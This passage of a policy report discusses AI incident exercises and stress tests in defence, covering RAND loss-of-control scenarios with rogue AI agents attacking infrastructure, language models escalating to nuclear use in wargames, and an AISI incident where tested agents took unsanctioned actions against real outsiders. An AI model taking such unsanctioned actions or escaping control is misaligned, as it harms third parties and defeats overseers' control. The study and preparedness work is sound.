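| 0:27 | 04:12 | The East site, 300 km away, reports two similar tracks. A technician says both sites installed an update last night. | Declare an AI incident and use the fallback procedure? |
| 0:40 | 04:25 | The South site reports four tracks. Crews can follow only 15 aircraft each by hand, and the morning's airliners arrive from 05:00. | Switch only the three sites with false tracks, or every site with the update? |
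| 1:15 | 05:30 | The raw radar at South shows an aircraft with no identification signal, heading for the coast. | Launch fighters, and on what evidence? |
| 1:30 | 05:45 | An ally that receives the same warnings asks whether it is under attack. A reporter asks about delayed flights. | Who tells them what, before anyone knows the cause? |
| 1:45 | 06:00 | The vendor offers a repaired build within 20 minutes, but installing it erases the old one. The cyber officer finds an unexplained login to the vendor's update server. | Repair the tool at once, or save the evidence first? |

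The aircraft in the fourth inject is real, a light aircraft with a broken transponder. It is included because players could otherwise do well by ignoring every warning. The login in the sixth inject is by an engineer working late, but the players cannot confirm this in time. The commander must therefore choose a response that would be acceptable whether the cause is a fault or an attack, such as copying the build and the logs from one site before repairing any of the sites.

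HSEEP requires a clear label on every exercise message. This is especially important here because a stray email about missiles could reach someone on real duty.

The evaluators use three measures, with standards taken from the plan.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First false track, 04:00 | The commander records that the tool may be at fault | 10 minutes |
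| Time to switch | Threshold reached, 04:12 | The commander has ordered all four updated sites onto the fallback procedure | 10 minutes |
| Who was told, and when | The commander declares an incident | Each person or body on the contact list has heard | 15 minutes for allies, 30 for the vendor |

Suppose the commander records her doubts at 04:09, declares an incident at 04:20 and switches the North and East sites. She orders the other two to switch at 04:41. Detection took nine minutes, within the standard, but the full switch took 29 minutes. The ally learned of the incident only when it called at 05:45, more than an hour late. The evaluators' notes show that the players spent most of the 21 minutes between the two orders working out which sites had the update.

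These figures measure how long people took to decide. They don't include the time radar crews would need to carry out the order, so the air force should follow up with a drill. If a crew needs 12 minutes to change over, the sites would have relied on a faulty tool for 41 minutes after reaching the threshold.

Immediately after play, the players discuss what went well and badly in a session called a hotwash. The facilitator and evaluators then hold their own debrief to compare notes while they still remember the details. Players often recall deciding earlier than they did, so the evaluators should have the actual decision times in front of them.

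For each problem the exercise revealed, the after-action report should record the objective, what happened, the probable reason and a corrective action with an owner and a deadline. Here, one entry might read: "The full switch took 29 minutes against a standard of 10. The commander could not see which build each site was running. The systems branch will add build numbers to her display by 1 March." The report alone does not ensure that corrective actions are carried out.

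### Choices that bias the result

An exercise can produce the answer its organisers expected. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately tilted their scenario towards the risk of loss of control. Players begin with a cyberattack of unknown origin, and the second turn confirms that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. This design is reasonable for studying what officials would want in such a crisis, but it cannot show how likely the crisis is or whether officials would ever have identified the cause.

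The air-defence exercise has the same problem if the invitation is headed "AI failure exercise", because everyone will suspect the tool at 04:01. The organisers could call it an air-defence exercise and prepare a second version in which the first tracks are real missiles. If a coin toss decides which version each group plays, players can't safely assume that the tool is wrong. A group that switches the tool off within three minutes in both versions has learned to distrust it rather than to detect a fault.

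Facilitators can steer a group without meaning to, for example by asking "Should you switch it off now?" instead of "What do you do next?" In RAND's AI exercises, players discuss courses of action that their imaginary staff present. This saves time, but an option that the organisers left out may never come up. Players could write down their own first choice before they see the list. That would also record junior officers' opinions before a general's could influence them.

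If no technical expert attends, the group may debate for half an hour whether the raw radar picture still exists. However, five engineers would not realistically be available at four in the morning, and including them will make the plan look better than it is. In the invented exercise, the vendor's engineer takes part by telephone, and the facilitator could make the players wait 15 minutes for her to answer.

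Senior people often send someone more junior. In RAND's four runs of the robot scenario, junior analysts made up nine of the 12 players in the third run, while all 11 players in the fourth were current or former government officials. A junior stand-in can discover that a plan is confusing, but not whether the minister would sign an order to close the airspace. If the minister can't come, the report should name her stand-in and list that decision as untested. Smith and colleagues publish the make-up of each group, so readers can judge which decisions were tested by people who could speak for the real decision-makers. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs, so a difference between groups could come from the players or from those changes.

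The choice of organisations also matters. In the 1993 Korean exercise, 42 of the 79 participants came from RAND or the Air Staff, the headquarters of the service that paid for the study. Millot and colleagues concluded that air power was "uniquely suited" to the missions the exercises raised. They may have been right, and they did not claim that their findings were statistically representative, but a group with more soldiers and diplomats might have stressed something else.

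### Language models as players

Officials are hard to gather for three hours, so organisers have begun to consider language models as substitutes. A model could play a missing minister or an adversary, or test a scenario before people use it. It could also play through the exercise a thousand times overnight.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) is the closest comparison of language models with human experts. In the study, 214 national security experts played a fictional US-China crisis in teams, and language models simulated the teams' decisions. The experts and the models agreed considerably in broad terms but differed significantly in individual actions. The models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on which model was used and what instructions it was given. The discussions they simulated among players lacked quality and maintained what the paper calls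 a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results.

The last two findings matter most for an exercise on AI failure. The air-defence scenario depends on a commander who wants to keep the tool, an engineer who doubts it and a civil aviation official who is worried about delays. If simulated players agree too readily and ignore their assigned characters, a thousand runs will repeat the same mistake, and the spread of their results will show little about how real officials differ.

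*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had models play eight rival nations. All five models tested showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, but newer ones are not obviously more cautious. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models play nuclear crises against one another, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games. His scenarios were about nuclear confrontation, so the figure does not apply to a radar fault. Neither study had human players for comparison.

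Models are more useful before an exercise than during it. The organisers could ask one to play the air-defence scenario 50 times and look for injects that have only one sensible answer, or for facts that contradict each other. During the exercise, a model can play the adversary by suggesting moves that a human controller accepts or rejects. Either use would require a model on a suitably secure network, since the scenario reveals how the air force would respond to a false alarm.

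Before using a model as a player, organisers should test it on exercises that people have already played. A scenario with records from ten human groups would be a good start. The organisers would give the model the same briefings, then compare its decisions, the disagreements and the time taken to change a decision with those of the human groups. They would have to repeat the test for every new model and check that the published after-action report was not in its training data.

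## What government exercises have found

In the invented air-defence exercise, participants rehearse a fault in the air force's own AI tool, with no attacker involved. Published exercises almost never cover such a fault. Since 2024, governments and research institutes have described about a dozen exercises or series of exercises on AI and national security, and most concern an enemy, a criminal or a runaway system that someone else built.

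Organisers use the term "AI exercise" for three activities: rehearsing a failure of an AI system that the players' own organisations depend on, rehearsing an attack by someone using AI, and bringing officials and companies together to speed up AI adoption. A government that has held an "AI exercise" may therefore not have prepared for the failure it is most likely to face. For example, an army that has practised against AI-assisted hackers still doesn't know how quickly it would notice a fault in its own targeting aid.

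### Attacks on AI systems

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the defence of US civilian networks, ran the two exercises that come closest to rehearsing a failure of one's own AI. In June 2024, more than 50 specialists from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency, met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. They worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA called the session the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents.

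Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system needs a different playbook from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). This is plausible because staff can often restore a clean copy of the software after an ordinary intrusion, but if someone has poisoned a model's training data, every copy of the model has the same fault. A CISA official told FedScoop that the agency also wanted the exercise to give experienced and new AI companies a common vocabulary (*CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*).

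The second exercise brought in critical infrastructure companies that use AI in their operations. They tested a draft of the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, which also provides the exercise scenarios for others to use. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities and, according to CISA, what the agency may do with that information.

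That explanation is useful because a company's lawyers will want to know who will see a report before they approve it. But the playbook creates no duty to report, and it is about cybersecurity, so it would offer little to a headquarters whose summary tool confuses two villages when no attacker is involved. CISA's announcements describe who took part and why, but not how long the players took to share a warning or what they failed to share.

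### Loss of control

Two organisations have rehearsed responding to an AI system that escapes its developer's control. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation, held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and others. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and a report that China might have built artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person.

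The institute's account lists the questions that players struggled with, such as how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate, but not what they decided. Its most concrete finding is one attendee's remark that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". The attendee also doubted that anyone could write a plan for every such threat.

RAND's robot scenario produced a much fuller record. It begins with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that AI agents with no known motive carried it out and are taking control of factories. Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

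- If China was responsible, players saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

A president could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to help secure the world's networks, so the players looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. These steps may be the most practical result of the exercise, since officials could prepare all of them now.

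Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but they did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off. When they needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too broad for deciding which machines to shut down.

### Attacks that use AI

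In the European exercises, 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries played cabinet ministers. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the scenario, criminals carry out large-scale cyberattacks using a fictional model called FlowGPT, whose developer the players' government has funded. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it, and the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer is then of little use.

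Shamir and colleagues report that the funding made ministers' choices harder. Acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a firm they considered a strategic asset. Ministers also had no independent way to judge the model's risks. Their agencies lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so ministers could not decide what to protect first.

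On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played a war game against an AI agent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, built the agent, Red Kraken, and trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the scenario, a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Each side distributed tokens across ten targets. Five were conventional, such as ports and freight rail. The other five concerned AI and data, such as logistics software and prompt injection (feeding a model malicious instructions). A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

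The members spread their defences widely. In the first of three moves, Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. In the second, it also targeted logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers with terminals. In the third, it attacked the data that AI-enabled logistics software uses to forecast demand and route cargo. CSIS concludes that an adaptive attacker will move towards whatever the defender has left exposed.

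The rules may account for much of that result. If the agent could see the members' tokens before placing its own, as CSIS's description of the first move suggests, it had a large advantage. Suppose each side has 30 tokens. If the defender puts three on each of the ten targets, the attacker can win five of them by placing six tokens on each. If the defender instead puts six on each of five targets, the attacker can win six by placing 15 tokens across the five empty targets and nine on a defended one. Any competent opponent would play this way, whether or not it had studied Chinese doctrine.

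CSIS also says the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. One game cannot establish this without a comparison, such as with the moves human China specialists make against the same defences. CSIS recommends that Congress fund more games with AI agents and test draft bills against them. This is reasonable, but it would fund the kind of work CSIS does.

The game was meant to examine what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, according to the House committee's announcement, carried by EIN Presswire. Anthropic had shown Congress the model finding software flaws. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the players, said afterwards that Taiwan was ill-prepared and that the United States should explore including cyber weapons in its foreign military sales. The game gave little evidence for either view because its targets were American transport and logistics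 systems.

Two other RAND scenarios also concern hostile or reckless use of AI. In the societal warfare games, China exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and job losses caused by AI, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) reports that players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence in time to respond, and that state and local officials might face the attack before hearing from federal agencies. In the viral uplift scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic while several countries and groups race to acquire similar weapons. According to Shenk and colleagues, players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

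Another RAND scenario fits none of the three purposes, because it involves no failure or attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which players hear that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support, and the players have to decide whether to believe it.

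### Faster adoption

A US Army tabletop exercise on 27 April 2026 was meant to speed up the Army's adoption of AI tools, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an article by the Army's own press office. Fourteen senior executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met at the Pentagon. In the scenario, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools it should adopt, and the exercise also covered policy gaps that might slow adoption. The Army intends to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

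At the earlier exercise, in September 2025, about 15 chief executives helped launch Project ARIA, a programme to supply AI models to units in the field, automate budgeting and manage supply chains. Companies that sell AI are well placed to explain what it can do, but they have a commercial interest in the answer. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said he took away 19 items for improvement, none of them a specific product.

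The Army's account does not mention any of its own AI agents failing. Organisers could easily add such a failure. Players would choose an AI tool in the first turn and learn in the second that it has been blocking the Army's own supply orders as suspected attacks. The executives could then say who would notice, who could switch the tool off and what the Army would use instead.

### The exercises compared

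| Exercise and organiser | Date | Players | Scenario | Runs | Main reported result | What it rehearses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First CISA exercise | June 2024 | Over 50 specialists from companies and agencies | Cybersecurity incident in an AI-enabled system | 1 | Players saw a need for a separate playbook | Failure of one's own AI, through a security incident |
| Second CISA exercise | Later in 2024 | AI companies and infrastructure companies that use AI | Similar | 1 | Test of the draft playbook | The same |
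| Loss-of-control simulation, Institute for Security and Technology | April 2025 | Symposium attendees | Possible loss of control at an AI company | 1 | No plan in place, in one attendee's view | Failure of a company's AI |
| Robot scenario, RAND | Spring 2025 | 50 officials, former officials and analysts | Cyberattack by rogue AI agents | 4 | The response depends on who is to blame | Attack by an AI that nobody controls |
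| Two Moonshots, RAND | Published October 2025 | Players advising the US president | Race with China for AGI | 6 | Government cannot readily check claims about AGI | None of the three |
| Viral uplift, RAND | Published April 2026 | 119 officials, analysts and specialists | Release of an AI-generated virus | 10 | Early warning of outbreaks comes first | Misuse of AI |
| Societal warfare, RAND | June 2025 to April 2026 | Former officials, law students, academics and RAND staff | Chinese influence campaign, then physical attacks | 7 | Attribution is slow and coordination weak | Hostile campaign that exploits distrust of AI |
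| European exercises, RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Published July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each country | Criminals misuse a state-backed model | 3 | Officials need agreed thresholds | Attack that uses AI |
| Red Kraken, CSIS with two House committees | July 2026 | Members of Congress against an AI agent | Cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis | 1 | The attacker moved to undefended logistics software | Attack that uses AI, partly against AI |
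| First US Army exercise | September 2025 | About 15 chief executives | Not described | 1 | Launch of Project ARIA | Adoption |
| Second US Army exercise | April 2026 | 14 senior executives with Army leaders | AI-driven attacks on Army networks | 1 | 19 items for improvement | Adoption |

None of these exercises is known to have covered a government-run AI system failing without an attack. CISA's two exercises and the last move of Red Kraken involve attacks on AI systems. In the loss-of-control scenarios, the AI belongs to a company or the players cannot identify its owner.

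The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation organised a full-day exercise in spring 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) calls the exercise's findings preliminary. *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combined five more RAND exercises with interviews and a literature review to study what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks.

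One explanation for the missing type is that it attracts less interest from ministers, donors and journalists than exercises about a Chinese attack or a rogue AI. Few people besides radar operators would attend an exercise about a radar tool that mistakes wind farms for missiles. Defence ministries may also hold such exercises in secret, because the results would reveal where their systems fail, which leaves outsiders unable to learn from them.

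### Findings that recur

Four problems appeared in several exercises. The European officials argued about when a run of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, and players in RAND's viral uplift scenario debated thresholds for escalation and deterrence. The European officials also relied on the developer's account of its model, as did the players who had to judge an American company's claim to have built AGI. Attribution was slow in the robot and societal warfare scenarios. Players in most of the series found the channels between governments, or between levels of government, too weak to use in a crisis.

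Some of these findings follow from how the scenarios were written. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn of the robot scenario, so players could be expected to find attribution difficult. Ministers in the European scenario had no independent way to test FlowGPT, so they wanted one. RAND also reports, from the societal warfare games, that hostile stories succeed because their audience already distrusts government and AI companies. That may be true, but the American public took no part in the games, so the players must have been accepting what the scenario told them or drawing on what they already believed.

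Other findings came from the players' knowledge of their own institutions. When serving officials don't know who could shut down a fleet of delivery robots, or have no assessment of which power stations are most exposed, they are describing a real gap in their government, which the organisers did not script. These findings therefore deserve more weight, and a ministry can check them in an afternoon by asking who could shut down the robots or requesting the assessment.

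The Medicare breach also involved problems similar to three of the four. Services Australia rated the breach "low", OpenAI's warning took nine days to reach the AI Safety Institute, and the government at first depended on the company's account. The slow channel, however, was inside one government. The case shows that such problems occur in real incidents, but not that the remedies would work.

To speed up attribution, the players wanted the US government to build a capability to analyse AI agents quickly and trace their owner. The real intrusions support a different remedy, a duty on developers to search their logs within a day of a government request. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The duty would cost far less than a new analysis unit and might be faster. It would not help if the agents came from a hostile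 state or from someone running an open-weight model on rented computers, so a government would eventually need both measures.

### Where players disagreed

Participants disagreed most sharply about China. Players in all four runs of the robot scenario wanted a back channel to Beijing so the two governments could coordinate against a rogue AI agent. In the Two Moonshots scenario, Predd and colleagues found that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried most about the dangers of AGI were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The European officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence on threats only with trusted partners or also with potential adversaries.

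The scenarios explain part of this. Players will favour cooperation when they have just learned that rogue software is attacking every country, but not when they face a Chinese influence campaign. But the Two Moonshots players split even though they had the same facts. They disagreed about how dangerous AGI is and how lasting an advantage it would give whoever built it first, and another exercise is unlikely to resolve that.

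Players also differed over whether to restrict AI or use more of it. Some European officials proposed limiting access to the misused model. In every run of the robot scenario, at least some players wanted to develop AI for cyberdefence quickly, and the Army's exercises started from the assumption that this was right. A government can do both by restricting public access while giving defenders an early version. The second European turn involved an open-weight model, which weakens the case for relying on restrictions because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

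The European findings favour independence from AI developers, while some of the American ones favour partnership. Shamir and colleagues list independent technical capacity among the priorities and suggest that governments use public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information. Players in the robot scenario thought the government might have to work with AI companies because most of the experts are there. Some participants in Two Moonshots would have given the companies access to classified data. But a government that relies on a company's engineers to judge that company's model still lacks the independence the Europeans called for. It could borrow engineers from a competitor, but they would have their own reasons to find fault, so the government seems to need its own small permanent staff, even if they are less skilled.

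Participants also disagreed about what to tell the public. In the two robot groups that discussed it, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response. The European officials preferred to give specific, practical information to the people and organisations most at risk, rather than issue broad warnings or say nothing. Their approach seems better for most attacks, but it requires a government to know who is most at risk, and these officials did not.

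### How much weight the findings can bear

Agreement between the exercises is weaker evidence than it appears. RAND or RAND Europe designed five of the 11 exercises in the table, and those five account for 30 of the 36 runs. All five share a method, and the four American ones share some staff, so a finding that recurs across them is not fully independent confirmation.

The players were also a selected group. Of the 50 people in the robot scenario, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the same two-hour session. Claims about what officials would do in that crisis therefore rest largely on that session. The European exercises are stronger on this point because all the players were senior officials, but each country held only one session.

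Even a unanimous result across a few runs leaves a lot of room for doubt. If every one of *n* randomly chosen groups does the same thing, the lowest true share of groups that is consistent with this, at the usual 95 per cent level, is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

All four robot groups wanted a back channel to China. If they were a random sample, this result would give 95 per cent confidence that at least 47 per cent of such groups would want one. The same result from ten groups would raise that minimum to 74 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because RAND invited people with an interest in AI or national security rather than choosing them at random.

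Readers also have to trust the organisers' selection from their notes, because RAND analysts who had watched the robot exercises picked out the key issues afterwards. Smith and colleagues write that "many" or "some" participants held a view, so a reader cannot tell whether one former deputy secretary proposed an idea and the others agreed, or whether eight people insisted on it. A second team could sort the same notes without seeing the first team's list, and RAND could publish how often the two teams agreed.

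RAND paid for the robot exercises from its own income and from gifts, some from donors who also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. It says donors have no influence over its findings. Bias is more likely to come from the choice of scenario, since an organisation that studies AGI will write scenarios in which AGI matters. RAND's Rich Girven describes the aim of the series as preparedness, not prediction, and the results are most useful as a list of things to check.

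None of the published accounts includes a comparison group. Players say they need agreed thresholds, but no organiser has tested this by giving thresholds to half the groups and timing both halves. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*, an article on AI and nuclear weapons, calls for more experimental wargames of this type as evidence of how people behave under pressure.

Such an experiment is feasible. Suppose half of the groups without a written threshold would declare an emergency in time, compared with nine in ten of the groups with one. About 20 groups of each type would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With ten players per group, the experiment would need 400 people. RAND's four American scenarios have already been run 27 times in total. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future players either better-protected infrastructure or the means to attribute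 the attack quickly. If they assigned these versions at random and kept the rest of the scenario the same, they could find out whether the capabilities that players ask for would change what they do.

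## Stress tests of AI systems and of the organisations that depend on them

In the invented air-defence exercise, the commander took 29 minutes to order four radar sites to stop using a faulty AI tool. But no crew touched a radar, so nobody learned how many aircraft the crews could track by hand. A stress test raises the load or the severity of failure until a system or organisation stops meeting a stated standard. To find out how many aircraft the crews could handle, testers would switch the tool off, add simulated aircraft and note when the crews began to lose track of them. Unlike a discussion exercise, this test puts real equipment and people under load and shows whether the crews meet the standard.

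### The bank model

In early 2009, US regulators tested the country's 19 largest banks by estimating how much each would lose in a deep recession and how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) it would have left. Ten banks fell short and had to raise about $75 billion in total. The table applies the same four elements to the air-defence tool, with invented figures.

| Element | US bank test, 2009 | Air-defence tool |
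|---|---|---|
| Adverse scenario | Unemployment averages 10.3 per cent in 2010 | Two of six radar sites fail and an enemy jams a third |
| Measured variable | Common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | Share of aircraft in range that the headquarters tracks correctly |
| Pass mark | 4 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Required remedy | A plan within a month and new capital within six | A manual tracking crew stays on duty until the tool passes a retest |

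The pass mark has to be set before the test, because a commander who wants to keep the tool will otherwise decide that a score such as 91 per cent is good enough. A failed test also has to trigger the remedy automatically, or it will only add to the list of known problems.

In other ways, bank stress tests are a poor guide for defence. They only calculate the effects of a shock, whereas a defence test can produce a real one, for example by jamming a receiver. A bank's capital covers losses from any source, but a backup in defence may help against only some failures. A spare radar crew, for instance, is no help against poisoned training data. Unlike a recession, an enemy who learned the test scenario would choose a different attack, so a defence ministry usually can't publish its results as the Federal Reserve can for each bank.

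Bank stress tests also show how a pass can mislead. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the European test of July 2011, but governments had to break it up that October. The test had measured whether banks had enough capital, but Dexia ran short of cash. An air force could make the same mistake by testing whether its tool detects aircraft when the main danger is that it reports aircraft that are not there.

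### Jamming, deception and deliberate faults

Operational testing puts a system in the hands of ordinary users in realistic conditions. Few defence results have been published, but they show large drops in accuracy when conditions change. In 2024 Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps on Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, but in snow Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, told Defense One that an experimental targeting system was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time when its images came from an unfamiliar angle, although its confidence rating was 90 per cent.

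An enemy can also make a good test result out of date. Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell that does not depend on AI, hit its targets in Ukraine about 70 per cent of the time at first. According to congressional testimony by the defence analyst Daniel Patt, Russian jamming cut that to 6 per cent within weeks. A test under the previous year's jamming would not have shown this drop.

In a red-team attack, people try to defeat the system by any means the rules allow. Paul Scharre describes one in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers had trained a sensor to detect people, and eight US Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The sensor, which the engineers had tested on people walking, detected none of the eight.

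Red teams are good at finding weaknesses, but their results are a poor measure of how common those weaknesses are. In a Pentagon trial of language models for military medicine, more than 200 clinicians and analysts produced over 800 findings of possible weaknesses or bias. The number of findings depends on how hard they looked, so a second trial with 400 findings would not show that the models had improved.

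Fault injection is a more controlled test, in which testers introduce a known fault and see whether anyone notices it. To test the summary tool from the Karsa case, they could add a second village of the same name to the database, withhold one night's reports, or set one server's clock 40 seconds slow. If analysts catch 12 of 20 planted errors before a summary leaves the headquarters, their catch rate is 60 per cent. The headquarters could not have learned this rate by studying past incidents. Testers must attach a hidden label to each planted error, and a controller must intercept anything the analysts send to the artillery during the test.

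### What a clean result proves

Suppose the summary tool gets through 300 independent trials without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If an AI tool makes no errors in about 300 trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 1 per cent, so it could still make 100 errors in 10,000 uses. When no errors occur, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing with the same confidence that the tool errs less than once in 10,000 uses would therefore take about 30,000 trials without an error.

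The 1 per cent bound assumes that the trials are independent. If testers ran the tool ten times on each of 30 reports, and its errors depend mostly on the report, they have closer to 30 independent trials and a bound of nearly 10 per cent. The trials must also resemble real use. Testing Maven only on summer images, however many, would not have revealed its trouble with snow, and an enemy will search for an input that makes the tool fail instead of picking inputs at random.

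One reason to test a system under stress is that a rare failure may not appear in a year of normal use. Testers of a tool that uses radar data, for example, could remove 10, 20 and then 30 per cent of the data. They may find that accuracy drops from 94 to 61 per cent at some point after 20 per cent is removed. The test doesn't measure how often the tool fails under normal conditions, but it shows roughly how much data the tool can lose before it becomes unreliable.

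### Ten runs out of 122

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent of the runs. A standard way to put a range on a proportion this small is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

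With *p̂* = 10/122, *n* = 122 and *z* = 1.96, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4.5 to 14 per cent. But the observed rate is an average across runs of seven models, which differed widely.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
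| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

All these rates apply only to unusual conditions. The agents had a hard cybersecurity challenge and open internet access. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents with correct instructions sometimes misbehaved too. AISI says it does not yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

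The intervals are also too narrow because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. If 122 linked runs contain only as much information as 61 independent ones, the overall interval widens to roughly 3.6 to 18 per cent.

The rate is uncertain, but if it is 8 per cent, 50 further runs under the same conditions would produce about four with unsanctioned actions, and the chance of none would be below 2 per cent. Testers should therefore design the network on the assumption that unsanctioned actions will happen. AISI now plans to tighten controls on internet access and to use monitoring that can block an action during a run.

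AISI also unintentionally tested its own organisation. Its staff responded quickly, stopping every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July. But the alert came from general network monitoring about three days after the behaviour began, and nobody had set a standard for how soon AISI should notice such behaviour.

### Retesting after an update

A test result applies to one version of a system in one setting. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons required testers to check that critical safety features still worked after any later change. The directive did not cover software that only advises people, such as a tool that recommends targets.

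Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 text would extend the policy to AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Defense would have to set rules for override mechanisms and operational resilience, match testing and training to mission risk, and set timelines for reviewing approved systems. The committee's summary says the updated policies would cover "rapid revalidation", but the bill never uses the word revalidation. It calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models, data or operational context. Unless negotiators add a few words to fix this, a Department in a hurry could follow the text by deploying faster and leaving the retest for the next periodic review.

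The section sets no pass marks, which is sensible in a statute, and does not define a material change. It would require reports to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032, and these would have to include which systems the Department had approved, restricted or suspended. If no system is ever restricted, legislators will have reason to ask how hard the tests are.

Current law sets a slower schedule. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 gives the Department until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Department use it in a year. A targeting tool with 40 expert users could therefore be exempt, although its errors might do more harm than those of an office chatbot with 40,000 users.

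An organisation cannot repeat every test after every update if the vendor updates monthly and a full test takes six weeks. It can instead run the old and new builds on the same recorded cases, which takes hours. Suppose the old build of the air-defence tool gets 960 of 1,000 cases right and build 7.1 gets 978. Overall accuracy has improved, but the new build may have corrected 30 old errors and introduced 12 new ones. If all 12 are wind farms that it mistakes for missiles, the air force should not install it. A bad result can also trigger the full test.

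### Working without the AI

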